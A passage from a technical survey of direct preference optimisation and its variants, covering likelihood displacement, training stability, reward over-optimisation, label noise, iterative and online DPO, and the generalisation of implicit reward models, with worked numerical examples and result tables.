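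In *DPO-Shift*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) multiply the dispreferred response's implicit reward by a number $f$ between 0 and 1. If both log-probabilities fall by the same amount, the margin then shrinks, whereas in ordinary DPO it stays the same. They prove that a DPO-Shift step leaves the preferred response more likely than a DPO step does if the gradients of the two log-probabilities overlap. This condition held for 71.4% of UltraFeedback pairs with a Llama 3 8B model after SFT. They also predict a smaller margin, which means the model separates the two responses less well. They recommend keeping $f$ close to 1, and report better scores than DPO on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions.

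The table shows how much each loss has changed since the start of training, for the original example and a more extreme version. The preferred log-probability is −45 in both. A negative change means the loss has fallen, so it rewards the displaced policy.

| Loss, with β = 0.1 | Change in loss, dispreferred at −60 | Change in loss, dispreferred at −80 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −0.38 | −0.64 |
| DPO with SFT term, α = 1 | +2.62 | +2.36 |
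| DPOP, λ = 5 | +0.28 | −0.49 |
| DPO-Shift, f = 0.75 | −0.28 | −0.59 |
| Bounded-DPO, λ = 0.5 | +0.12 | +0.12 |

DPO-Shift still rewards both policies, which shows how little it changes DPO when $f$ is near 1. The table shows which policies each loss permits, but training moves in small steps and may never reach them.

Guo and colleagues instead restore the missing part of DPO's regulariser. Comparing every possible response is impossible, so their method, PRO, treats all unlabelled responses as one combined response. Its probability is 1 minus the total probability of the labelled responses, which takes almost no computation. For long texts, this probability is close to 1 under both models, so its log-ratio stays near zero and gives the labelled responses a fixed level for comparison. In theory, the best policy then makes preferred responses more likely and dispreferred ones less likely,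 relative to that level. The proof assumes that a best policy exists, which depends on the regulariser's weight, and that the model can represent any distribution. Guo and colleagues report results comparable to or better than DPO's.

Pipano and colleagues replace the KL penalty with one that is lowest when the policy matches the reference model. Their loss, SquaredPO, divides $\beta$ by $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ separately for each response, so a small fall in the dispreferred response's probability produces a large margin. At $\beta = 0.1$, DPO needs a log-ratio gap of 10 for a margin of 1. SquaredPO reaches the same margin if the dispreferred response becomes about six times less likely and the preferred one doesn't change. Raising the preferred response's probability can add at most 0.04 to the margin. The method seems to reduce displacement mainly by letting training stop sooner.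 Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on summaries of Reddit posts and report less displacement and performance competitive with DPO's.

Remedies that weaken the push away from rejected responses may also reduce generalisation. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates this push in DPO from the push towards preferred responses. The push away had no clear effect on familiar prompts, but it influenced behaviour on unfamiliar ones later in training. The paper suggests that this may be one reason DPO generalises better than SFT. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) keeps both pushes, but searches for small changes to the weights that make preferred responses more likely and rejected ones less likely at the same time.

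### When displacement is harmless

The best policy under the KL-penalised objective sometimes makes a preferred response less likely. In the earlier three-response example at $\beta = 0.02$, it makes B much less likely, even though B has a higher reward than A, because C has a higher reward still. If the dataset contained only the pair in which B beats A, this would count as displacement, though the policy would have improved. But DPO would have no label showing that C is better, so whether it reached this policy would depend on how the network generalises.

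Because DPO has often improved general instruction following, Razin and colleagues infer that displacement is often benign there. Many answers to an ordinary question are acceptable, so probability lost by one good answer can easily shift to another. When a model must refuse, however, the probability lost by a refusal may shift to a harmful answer.

Developers can detect displacement by tracking the log-probability of preferred responses during training. To tell whether the displacement is benign or catastrophic, they also need to generate new responses from the model and check them. The contextual preference accuracy of Wills and colleagues wouldn't reveal the problem, because it counts a pair as correct even if both responses have lost probability.

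### Policy gradients and wrong answers

Reinforcement learning also lowers the probability of bad responses, which can have a similar side effect. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) studies GRPO, an algorithm that samples a group of answers to each prompt and compares each answer's score with the group average. Answers that score below the average get a negative advantage, so training makes them less likely. The paper found that the probability of correct answers often rose very little or even fell. It calls this lazy likelihood displacement, which is broader than Razin and colleagues' term because it includes very small gains.

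*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) extends the analysis to models that use search tools. It finds that the effect is worse when the model considers a wrong answer unlikely or when the wrong answer's embedding resembles that of a correct one. These conditions match the causes that Ren and Sutherland, and Razin and colleagues, found in DPO. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) proposes scoring each token to identify harmful ones before the update, so that training could weaken the penalty on parts that a wrong answer shares with a correct one.

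Reinforcement learning can correct the displacement more easily than DPO because it scores new responses from the policy, which also gives PPO some protection on responses missing from the data. In the refusal experiment, an accurate reward would have penalised harmful answers once the model began to give them.

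## Training stability and over-optimisation

In the original DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues describe RLHF as "often unstable" and DPO as stable. Stability can mean at least four things:

- the training loss falls smoothly
- the results don't depend much on the settings
- repeated runs with the same settings produce similar models
- quality holds up as training continues

A method can have one of these properties and lack the others. DPO's clearest advantage over PPO is the smoothness of its loss.

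### Noise in the policy gradient

PPO estimates its gradient from responses the policy has just sampled, so chance affects every update. Suppose a policy picks one of two responses with equal probability, the rewards are 11 and 10, and a single weight sets the difference between their logits. If the policy samples the better response, the gradient estimate is 11 × 0.5 = 5.5. If it samples the other one, the estimate is 10 × (−0.5) = −5. The average of 0.25 correctly favours the better response, but each estimate is at least 20 times as large, and on average half of them have the wrong sign. Averaging about 440 samples would reduce the standard error to the size of the true gradient.

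A good baseline removes most of this noise. Subtracting 10.5 from both rewards makes both estimates exactly 0.25, so one sample is enough. Subtracting 5 gives estimates of 3 and −2.5, which leaves about half the noise. PPO's value network has to learn the baseline during training, and Rafailov and colleagues note that this can also be difficult. Some earlier projects instead used the reward of a human-written answer as the baseline, which amounts to estimating it from a single sample.

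DPO needs no baseline, and its responses are fixed, so the noise comes only from which pairs land in each batch.

A smooth training loss is a poor guide to model quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu et al., 2024) compared many checkpoints of models trained with DPO, IPO and the hinge loss. For DPO and the hinge loss, neither the training loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward was clearly related to how often a judge preferred the model's summaries. IPO's accuracy had a weak positive relationship with quality, but only because larger models did better on both.

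### Sensitivity to settings

Xu and colleagues tested how much PPO's performance depends on its implementation. They started from a baseline with a batch size of 64 and added three changes one after another. In the table, dialogue scores come from a separate reward model. The other columns give pass@5 on APPS, which is the share of its programming problems that a model solves within five attempts.

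| Training | Dialogue score | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.532 | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% |
| Baseline PPO | 0.706 | 18.0% | 2.4% | 1.1% |
| + advantage normalisation | 0.716 | 38.1% | 11.4% | 4.6% |
| + larger batches | 0.716 | 42.3% | 14.6% | 7.5% |
| + moving reference model | 0.718 | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% |

Advantage normalisation subtracts the batch's average advantage and divides by the standard deviation. In the coding tasks, a program earned 10 points if it passed every test and 0 otherwise, so raw advantages could vary widely in size from one batch to the next. Averaging over 512 responses, the team's default, instead of 64 should cut the sampling noise by a factor of about 2.8.

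The moving reference model is a slowly updated average of the policy's own weights. Xu and colleagues argue that a fixed reference can keep the policy too close to the SFT model on difficult tasks. With a moving reference, the KL penalty limits how fast the policy changes rather than how far it ends up from the SFT model.

Much of PPO's reported instability therefore came from its implementation. Depending on the implementation, PPO either halved the SFT model's score on introductory problems or raised it by almost six points. In dialogue, even the baseline achieved nearly all of the gain, so the details mattered most where rewards were all-or-nothing. The coding rewards came from test cases, so the ablation doesn't show whether PPO would have exploited a flawed reward model. Checkpoints were also selected for their performance on validation data, which can hide a decline later in training.

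DPO was less sensitive to $\beta$ than PPO in the same paper's test. As $\beta$ varied between 0.05 and 0.2, DPO's dialogue score stayed between 0.597 and 0.611, while PPO's ranged from 0.629 to 0.720. However, PPO's lowest score was still higher than DPO's highest, and the tested range of $\beta$ was narrow compared with the spread of best values that Gorbatovski and colleagues found for DPO.

Kruzhilov's experiments showed that the learning rate and $\beta$ have to suit each other, because $\beta$ also multiplies DPO's gradient. Rafailov and colleagues used a learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$ in the scaling study, and Xu and colleagues used $10^{-6}$ for DPO and $10^{-5}$ for PPO's policy. Neither group tested other rates, so their results don't show how much error in the learning rate DPO tolerates. The original DPO paper claimed good results with "virtually no tuning", but Lambert recalls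 that people took from May until about autumn 2023 to find data and settings that made DPO work.

DPO also depends heavily on the model it starts from. With a 13-billion-parameter Code Llama model, Xu and colleagues found that DPO's average pass@5 on APPS was 12.8% when it started from an SFT model but 0.24% when it started from the pretrained model. PPO scored 15.1% and 13.8% respectively. On a harder set of competition problems, one pass of DPO reduced a 34-billion-parameter model's success rate from 15.2% to zero, and the model wrote many meaningless snippets of code, a more severe failure than baseline PPO's on APPS.

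In the original DPO paper's summarisation test, DPO was less sensitive than PPO to sampling temperature, which controls how random the generated text is. At high temperatures, PPO's performance could fall to that of the base model, while DPO's fell much less.

### Repeated runs

Because preference data don't determine the probabilities of responses outside the labelled pairs, two runs of DPO may end in different places.

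Rafailov and colleagues looked for this effect in a toy task, where a small recurrent network chose paths through a tree with three branches at each step. They trained it on three example paths and then applied DPO to a single preference between two of them. At $\beta = 0.1$, the probabilities moved erratically, and repeated runs ended with different probabilities for paths outside the preference data. IPO and the hinge loss gave similarly noisy results.

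One preference pair is an extreme case, and the experiment had no PPO run for comparison. PPO has an extra source of variation because it samples its own training responses, but Xu and colleagues report only one figure for each setting in their ablation. The evidence doesn't show which method is more repeatable.

### Over-optimisation against a reward model

A reward model only approximates what people want, so a policy can keep raising its score after the answers have stopped improving. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. To avoid paying for large numbers of human judgements, they used a fixed "gold" reward model to label responses and trained a second reward model on those labels. They then optimised against the second model and tracked the gold score.

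For reinforcement learning, the gold score follows a simple law. Let $d$ be the square root of the policy's KL divergence from the reference model. With constants $a$ and $b$ that depend on the reward model's size and the amount of training data, the gain in quality is

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{a/b-1}$. The gain disappears at $e$ times that distance, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times as large. If $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 0.4, quality peaks at a KL divergence of about 20 and returns to its starting level at about 148. The KL penalty can slow the policy's movement along this curve, but according to Rafailov and colleagues it has not been enough on its own to prevent over-optimisation.

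Reinforcement learning can also deteriorate in other ways. *RPO* (2026) reports that GRPO's response length collapsed around the 200th iteration on a 7-billion-parameter model, and that its accuracy fell by 8.6% on a 1.5-billion-parameter one. The paper, which proposes a more stable alternative, attributes these problems to sparse rewards and GRPO's reliance on comparisons within a group, so they seem distinct from exploiting a reward model.

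### Over-optimisation without a reward model

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but its developers noticed a slight fall in performance late in one run and left open whether DPO could over-optimise. In a 2024 scaling study, Rafailov and colleagues tested this by training Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. They trained each size with DPO, IPO and the hinge loss at seven values of $\beta$, for 63 combinations in all, and each run made one pass through the data. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset on 256 held-out prompts.

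Win rates for all three losses rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. Runs that allowed the policy to move further from the reference model often peaked after only a quarter of the data, then got worse as the KL divergence kept growing. At the study's batch size of 128, that peak came after about 180 updates, soon after the 150-update learning-rate warmup ended. Even a single full pass through the data could therefore take a model well past its best point.

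The smallest models reached much higher KL divergences under the same settings and began to deteriorate almost immediately. IPO seemed less prone to the problem, and its 6.9-billion-parameter model showed little or none. But the study compared losses at the same $\beta$, and Tang and colleagues had shown that IPO's squared loss keeps the policy closer to the reference model than DPO's loss does at a given $\beta$. Some of IPO's advantage may therefore come from a stronger constraint.

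The law from reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates well. Its typical error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well as the law. The results therefore support a peak followed by a decline, but do not favour this particular formula. With 256 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about three percentage points, so the pattern across runs is more informative than any single result.

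Later tests on Gemma 2 2B used dialogue data instead of summaries and produced similar curves for DPO and the hinge loss. Win rates also rose and then fell as the preferred responses lost probability, which suggests that win rates can improve while some likelihood displacement occurs. The study included no PPO runs, so it shows that both approaches over-optimise but not which one does so sooner.

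PPO and DPO over-optimise for different reasons. PPO shifts the policy towards responses that the reward model overrates. DPO doesn't optimise against a reward model in this way, but any error in its implicit reward directly changes the policy's probabilities, including those of responses missing from the data.

Rafailov and colleagues also suggest a more specific mechanism, in which each token's score estimates the reward available after choosing that token. The value of a partial response then depends on a soft maximum over every possible next token, including tokens that never follow that text in the data. With a small $\beta$, the soft maximum approaches the ordinary maximum, and one overrated token can inflate the estimated value. This would help explain why runs with a small $\beta$ deteriorate sooner, although they offer it as an interpretation and don't isolate the effect.

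### Longer responses

Length is one of the easiest features for a model to exploit. If labellers tend to choose longer answers, a model can fit many preference pairs by favouring length. The scaling study cites work by Park and colleagues, who found that DPO models' responses kept getting longer during training after their win rates stopped improving.

Rafailov and colleagues generated responses to held-out prompts and tested how well length alone predicted the log-ratio between the policy and the reference model. Length was a much better predictor for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the larger ones, and it was also a better predictor in runs that kept the policy close to the reference model. They think a model relies more on simple features, such as length, when it has little capacity or can't move far from the reference model.

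A common correction charges the policy a small amount $\alpha$ for each token it generates. Adding this charge to the KL-penalised objective and repeating DPO's derivation gives

$$-\log\sigma\big(m + \alpha\,(n_w - n_l)\big)$$

where $m$ is again the margin and $n_w$ and $n_l$ are the two token counts. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.005 and the responses differ by 100 tokens. At the start of training, the pair's weight in the gradient is 0.38 if the longer response won and 0.62 if the shorter one won, instead of 0.5 in both cases. The model therefore learns less from preferences that length could explain.

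Length regularisation didn't prevent over-optimisation in the scaling study's test on the 2.8-billion-parameter model, and may have made it worse. It raised length-adjusted win rates, but with a looser KL constraint the regularised model did worse than the unregularised one. The policy can evidently exploit features other than length.

An automated judge can also miss over-optimisation. In the DPO experiments, GPT-4 preferred longer and more repetitive summaries than people did when the prompt asked only which summary was better. Asking it to consider conciseness brought its judgements closer to people's.

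### Label noise and conservative DPO

Wrong labels make over-optimisation worse because DPO keeps widening the margin on them too. Conservative DPO (cDPO), which Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's developers, proposed in 2023, applies the label smoothing described earlier, with $\epsilon$ as the assumed chance that a label is wrong. For one pair, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cDPO}} = -(1-\epsilon)\log\sigma(m) - \epsilon\log\sigma(-m)$$

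The derivative with respect to the margin is $\sigma(m) - (1-\epsilon)$. It is zero at

$$m = \log\frac{1-\epsilon}{\epsilon}$$

so even a unanimous pair has a finite target. The earlier target of 2.2 for $\epsilon = 0.1$ is a log-ratio gap of 22 at $\beta = 0.1$. With $\epsilon = 0.25$ the target is 1.1, a gap of 11. Beyond the target, the gradient reverses and pulls the margin back. Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović (2024), in *Would I Lie To You?*, prove the result for the same function applied to scores from a separate output layer, and the calculation is identical for DPO's margin.

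cDPO limits the damage from label noise but doesn't correct for it. Suppose 90% of people prefer a response and 10% of the labels are then flipped at random. The data will show an 82% preference. The margin that minimises DPO's loss for that pair is 1.52, already below the correct 2.20, and cDPO with $\epsilon = 0.1$ lowers it to 1.13.

Fu and Xue (2026), in *TPMM-DPO*, compare their own method with robust DPO (rDPO), which does correct for random flips on average. If $\ell(m)$ is the ordinary DPO loss, the corrected loss is

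$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)\,\ell(m) - \epsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\epsilon}$$

In the example, rDPO's best margin is the correct 2.20. But for a pair with only one label, its loss falls without limit as the margin grows, so rDPO lacks the finite target that makes cDPO safe on unanimous data. It also requires a good estimate of the flip rate. Fu and Xue didn't test cDPO, but they found that with 10% of labels flipped, an rDPO model beat the SFT model in 65.9% of comparisons, while ordinary DPO did so in at most 61.5%.

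### Instability over repeated rounds

Iterative DPO, another name for online DPO, often uses the latest policy as the next reference model. Each round then has its own KL constraint, but nothing limits the policy's total distance from the original model. If every round reached its optimum for the same reward, two rounds would multiply a response's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ twice, which has the same effect as one round at half the $\beta$. In the earlier three-response example, five rounds at $\beta = 0.1$ would raise the best response's probability to 0.98, compared with 0.34 after one round.

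Fu and Xue ran three rounds on Llama 3.2 3B. In each round, a reward model labelled the new responses, and they flipped some of the labels at random. The table gives win rates against the SFT model.

| Labels flipped | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.2 | 62.0 | 63.9 |
| 10% | 56.8 | 61.5 | 59.7 |
| 30% | 53.0 | 55.4 | 53.2 |
| 70% | 49.2 | 46.7 | 42.8 |

Without added noise, the model improved in every round. At 10% noise, the win rate fell by only 1.8 points in the third round, a small change for a test with 1,000 prompts, but on prompts from a different dataset it fell from 57.4 to 51.1. Fu and Xue argue that errors accumulate because each round measures progress against a reference model that has already learned from wrong labels. They propose using a weighted average of all the earlier policies as the reference model, which raised the third-round win rate at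 10% noise to 68.4.

Repeated rounds can also become unstable even without label noise. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, analyse IPO when each policy influences both the next reference model and the next set of responses. Under circular preferences, where B beats A, C beats B and A beats C, large updates on mostly on-policy data can make the policy oscillate, shifting from A to B to C and back to A. Under consistent preferences, the policy can instead collapse onto very few responses. They also identify settings that guarantee convergence, and find similar behaviour for DPO.

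Part of the collapse comes from IPO's reward, which is a response's average win rate against the sampled alternatives. Suppose A beats B 70% of the time, A beats C 99% of the time, and B beats C 95% of the time. If 80% of the samples are C and the rest are split evenly between A and B, the average win rates of A and B differ by 0.07. If 10% are C, they differ by 0.18. With a KL coefficient of 0.1 and a uniform reference model, this makes A about twice as likely as B in the first case and about six times as likely in the second. As the policy improves, it samples fewer poor responses, so the next update separates the good ones more sharply. DPO's optimum doesn't depend on sampling in this way when the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly.

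Two other experiments illustrate such drift. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026), researchers gave a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model one of several mild artificial traits and then repeated DPO. Two of the traits tended to grow when each round started from the previous model, in some runs to an extreme, and sentences became much shorter. The traits mostly didn't grow when each round restarted from the original model. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) reports up to six rounds of DPO on a model that describes another model's internal activations in words. Most of the improvement came in the first few rounds, while repetition within outputs kept increasing, so the researchers chose a checkpoint by validation performance instead of taking the last one.

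Repeated training doesn't always degrade a model. In a 2024 safety experiment by Xu and colleagues, the share of safe responses rose from 86.7% after one round to 99.9% after four, and helpfulness stayed about the same.

### Memory and compute

Figures for the compute DPO uses are easier to find than measurements of how much it saves over PPO. In the scaling study, Rafailov and colleagues trained the 1-billion-parameter models on two Nvidia A40 GPUs, the 2.8-billion-parameter models on four, and the 6.9-billion-parameter models on four of the more powerful A100s. Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović trained a 551-million-parameter model with cDPO and an additional preference loss on a single A100. Each step processed 64 pairs and took 7.21 seconds on average, for a total of about 46 hours. Neither paper ran PPO on the same model and hardware.

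PPO holds more networks in memory than DPO and has to generate text, so it should use more compute per pass through the prompts. It may also need more passes. Xu and colleagues trained PPO for five passes on dialogue and 16 on code, but trained DPO for two passes on dialogue and one on code. They limited DPO to one pass on code because its performance deteriorated, so the shorter schedule was partly a response to instability.

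## What becomes of the reward model

People often say that DPO does without a reward model, but that can mean any of the following:

- Training uses no reward network apart from the policy.
- No learned scorer, whether a reward model or an AI judge, takes part at any stage.
- The method doesn't assume that a reward lies behind people's choices.

DPO does not use a separate reward network, but it still relies on a learned scorer unless its preference labels come from people or from a program that checks answers. In UltraFeedback, the dataset used in many of the experiments described so far, GPT-4 provided the labels. DPO also still assumes a reward, because its loss is derived from the Bradley-Terry model.

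DPO's implicit reward could in principle replace a reward model for scoring new responses, but it is often less accurate. This matters because the most successful versions of DPO need a source of labels for new responses.

### The implicit reward as a judge

A DPO policy used as a judge picks whichever of two responses has the higher implicit reward. Rafailov and colleagues did not settle how DPO generalises beyond its training data compared with learning from an explicit reward, though their early results suggested that it generalises similarly to PPO.

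Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained explicit and implicit reward models on the same preference pairs and measured how often each agreed with the labels on new pairs. They used two Gemma models and Mistral 7B as base models. They trained each reward model on one of three datasets, then tested it on held-out pairs from that dataset and on pairs from five others.

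On held-out pairs from the same dataset, the implicit reward and the reward model were about equally accurate, with the reward model doing better in 52% of experiments. On the other datasets, the reward model did better in over 90%. The paper reports that the implicit reward's accuracy dropped by 3% on average and 7% at most on unfamiliar data. A gap also appeared when only the prompts changed, from Reddit posts to news articles, or only the responses, from UltraFeedback's to those of Llama 3 8B.

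### Sensitivity to wording

The gap is puzzling because the two judges can start from the same language model and train on the same pairs with the same loss. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trace it to the way each one computes its score. A reward model multiplies the hidden embedding $h(x,y)$ of the whole text by a single weight vector. If training adjusts only that vector, a step on one pair changes the reward of some other response $y'$ to a prompt $x'$ in proportion to

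$$h(x',y')\cdot\big(h(x,y_w) - h(x,y_l)\big)$$

A response's reward therefore rises if its embedding is more like the preferred response's than the dispreferred one's, even if it shares no words with either. Suppose the embeddings are (1, 0.2) for "Yes" and (−1, 0.1) for "No", where the first number measures agreement. Training the model to prefer "Yes" moves the weights by (2, 0.1). This raises the reward for "Sure", at (0.9, −0.3), by 1.77 and lowers the reward for "Never", at (−0.8, 0.2), by 1.58.

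The implicit reward depends instead on each token's own unembedding vector. If the hidden embeddings stay fixed and each response is a single token, a DPO step on "Yes" and "No" changes only the vectors of those two tokens. The vectors for "Sure" and "Never" don't change, so the difference between their implicit rewards stays at zero. Razin and colleagues prove that, in this setting, the implicit reward's accuracy on unseen tokens remains at 50% no matter how long training lasts.

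With longer responses, the implicit reward can do worse than chance, because changing the probability of one wording can push the probability of its synonyms the opposite way. Making "I agree" more likely can make "I concur" less likely, and making "I disagree" less likely can make "I object" more likely. Researchers tested this by training both a reward model and an implicit reward to prefer four responses that agreed with a statement over four that disagreed. Both ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the reward model was still always right, but the implicit reward was right only about 2% of the time.

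Eight handwritten responses make an extreme test. The next table gives more realistic results, averaged over six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters.

| Training data | Test pairs | Reward model accuracy | Implicit reward accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Held-out pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Paraphrased or translated responses | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
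| Mathematics | Held-out pairs | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The implicit reward did much worse than the reward model when the subject stayed the same but the wording changed. When the subject changed, it did as well or better, by 10 percentage points in one case. This qualifies the view in *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) that DPO is simpler but generalises less well. It also differs from Lin and colleagues' finding that the reward model nearly always won on unfamiliar data, but that data consisted of chat, question answering and summaries rather than mathematics and code. The papers' results also differ on held-out UltraFeedback pairs, where Razin and colleagues found a gap of more than 10 points. The papers used different models, so the size of the gap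 may depend on the model and the training settings.

Razin and colleagues rule out another explanation for the gap. Raising a response's implicit reward means raising its probability, so a model might have to learn to write good answers in order to recognise them. They prove that it doesn't have to, because the total probability of correct answers needs to grow by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$ for the implicit reward to score every correct answer higher than every incorrect one by $\delta$. With $\delta = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, that factor is about 22,000. A model that started with one correct answer in a trillion attempts could learn to score all answers this way while still producing only one correct answer in 45 million attempts.

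They tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. These are easy to check but hard to find. A 1-billion-parameter model's implicit reward picked the correct route in 99.3% of held-out pairs, compared with 98.0% for a reward model, yet the model never produced a correct route. The earlier argument that a gap between generation and verification favours RLHF may still hold for the policies that the two methods train, but it doesn't explain why the implicit reward is less accurate.

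### Choosing tokens with the implicit reward

*Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) uses the implicit reward while the model generates text. Greedy decoding picks the DPO policy's most likely token, but the paper argues that this policy inherits biases from the SFT model. The method therefore scores each token by how much DPO training raised its probability.

| Token | SFT probability | DPO probability | Ratio |
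|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | 0.50 | 1.1 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.30 | 3 |
| C | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 10 |

In this invented example, greedy decoding would pick A. Choosing by the ratio alone would give C, which might make no sense in the sentence. The method first discards tokens to which the DPO policy assigns very low probability, such as C, and then picks B, which has the highest remaining ratio. The reference model has to run alongside the policy, so generation takes more compute.

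### One round of iterative DPO

Ordinary DPO needs no judge during training, but iterative DPO needs one in every round:

1. **Sample.** The current policy writes several responses to each prompt.
2. **Score.** A labeller scores or ranks the responses. Suppose four responses to one prompt score 1.2, 0.9, 0.4 and −0.3.
3. **Form pairs.** A common rule takes the best response as preferred and the worst as dispreferred. Here the pair consists of the responses that scored 1.2 and −0.3, and the other two drop out.
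4. **Train.** The policy trains on the new pairs with the usual DPO loss.
5. **Replace the reference.** The trained policy often becomes the reference model for the next round, though some developers keep the original.

In online DPO, the policy samples new responses before every update. The loss stays the same, and no gradient passes through a reward network, but a labeller now has to judge responses throughout training. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) notes that frequent calls to a human annotator or reward model can add considerably to the cost. People are usually too slow and expensive for this, so a reward model or a language model acting as judge does the labelling.

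The labeller's errors then enter the training data, but less directly than in PPO, because DPO uses only the order of the scores. If the best response above had scored 12 instead of 1.2, the pair would have been the same. This limits the harm from a wildly inflated score but doesn't help if the order is wrong.

Choosing the highest- and lowest-scoring of several responses can also turn noise into a preference. If all the responses to a prompt are equally good and their scores differ only by random error, step 3 still produces a pair. With normally distributed errors, the gap between the pair's scores averages 2.1 standard deviations for four responses and 2.8 for eight, so sampling more responses makes a false preference look clearer. Random errors partly cancel over many prompts, but a systematic error, such as a bias toward long answers, pushes the policy in the same direction every time.

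Lin and colleagues measured how much the choice of labeller matters. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with DPO on UltraFeedback, which raised its AlpacaEval score from 5.88 to 10.09, and then ran two rounds of iterative DPO. The score rose to 13.86 with a reward model as the labeller, but only to 11.13 with the implicit reward. Both labellers had learned from the same data, none of it labelled by humans, but the reward model generalised better and produced the better policy.

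### The SafeRLHF experiment

Xu and colleagues tested whether DPO performs worse when its data don't match the model. They used Llama-2-7B and SafeRLHF, a dataset in which each pair of responses has separate labels for helpfulness and safety. They treated the more helpful response as preferred if both were safe, and the safer one otherwise. Evaluation models that played no part in training scored the results. In the table, a helpfulness score of zero means that the model was as helpful as Beaver, which the dataset's developers had released.

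| Training | Safe responses | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO from the Alpaca model | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after further SFT on SafeRLHF's safe responses | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | 86.7% | −3.22 |
| Iterative DPO, round 4 | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO from the Alpaca model | 99.5% | 1.69 |
| PPO after further SFT on SafeRLHF's safe responses | 99.6% | 4.47 |

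The extra SFT moved the model closer to the text in the preference data, and DPO's safety rate rose by 16.4 percentage points. Iterative DPO instead brought the data closer to the model. The SFT model wrote new responses, a learned reward model labelled them, and the policy from each round became the reference model for the next. This raised safety to PPO's level, but the model remained far less helpful than either PPO model.

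The improvement from iterative DPO can't be credited to fresh responses alone, because a reward model's labels also replaced the dataset's own. Filtering the original data helped as well. When the team removed pairs in which both responses were unsafe, offline DPO reached a safety rate of 80.8% and a helpfulness score of 2.46. Also removing pairs in which both responses were safe raised the safety rate to 95.8%, but helpfulness fell to −2.86, probably because those pairs had trained the model to be helpful.

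Accurate labels weren't always enough to improve the model. On the APPS programming problems, Xu and colleagues labelled the model's programs by running test cases, which left little room for error. But after iterative DPO, the 34-billion-parameter Code Llama scored 34.2% on introductory problems, below the 38.6% it had scored after SFT. When the model failed to write a correct program, the team used the dataset's solution as the preferred response, so some of the training data didn't come from the model.

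### Why on-policy data help

A preference pair has little effect on a model's behaviour if the model would hardly ever write either response. Suppose a policy gives four responses probabilities of 0.90, 0.09, 0.009 and 0.001. Learning to prefer the third to the fourth, even perfectly, directly affects only 1% of its output, while a label on the first two concerns 99%. Because all responses depend on the same weights, training on rare responses can also improve the model's preferences among common ones, but the tests with paraphrases showed that it can also shift them in the wrong direction.

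On-policy pairs also change as the model improves. Once the model has stopped making one mistake, its new responses contain the mistakes that remain, and the labeller can compare those responses. Training on a fixed dataset continues to correct mistakes the model no longer makes.

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) tested these ideas with the IPO loss on four tasks. An 11-billion-parameter "golden" preference model stood in for human judgement and labelled the original pairs. The offline policies trained directly on those pairs. For the online policies, a smaller preference model was first trained on the same pairs and then labelled responses sampled during training.

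The online policies therefore learned from an imperfect copy of the labels that the offline policies received, and had no other information about preferences. They still achieved a higher peak win rate on all four tasks, and usually did better at the same KL divergence from the SFT model. The gap was largest on summarisation and helpfulness. The team searched more widely for good offline settings than for online ones, so poor tuning of the offline runs is unlikely to explain the gap.

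To find the cause, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run and trained a new policy on the shuffled data. This policy had the same training prompts, responses and labels as the online one, but on most tasks it did little better than an ordinary offline policy. Greater variety in the online data therefore can't explain most of the gap. Light shuffling didn't hurt performance, so the responses don't have to come from the latest version of the policy.

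Training on better responses didn't close the gap either. Offline training improved only slightly on the SFT model when both responses in each pair came from a finished online policy, even though that policy wrote much better text than the SFT model. Pairs with at least one response from the SFT model worked better. In these offline runs, the responses' similarity to the starting model's output mattered more than their quality.

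In the experiments, how well a DPO-style policy ranked responses was also a poor guide to how well it wrote them. The offline policies correctly ranked 60–70% of the pairs in the preference dataset, while the online policies ranked about half or fewer correctly but wrote better responses. Among offline runs, ranking accuracy had little relationship with the quality of the responses, much as Rafailov and colleagues found for DPO in their scaling study.

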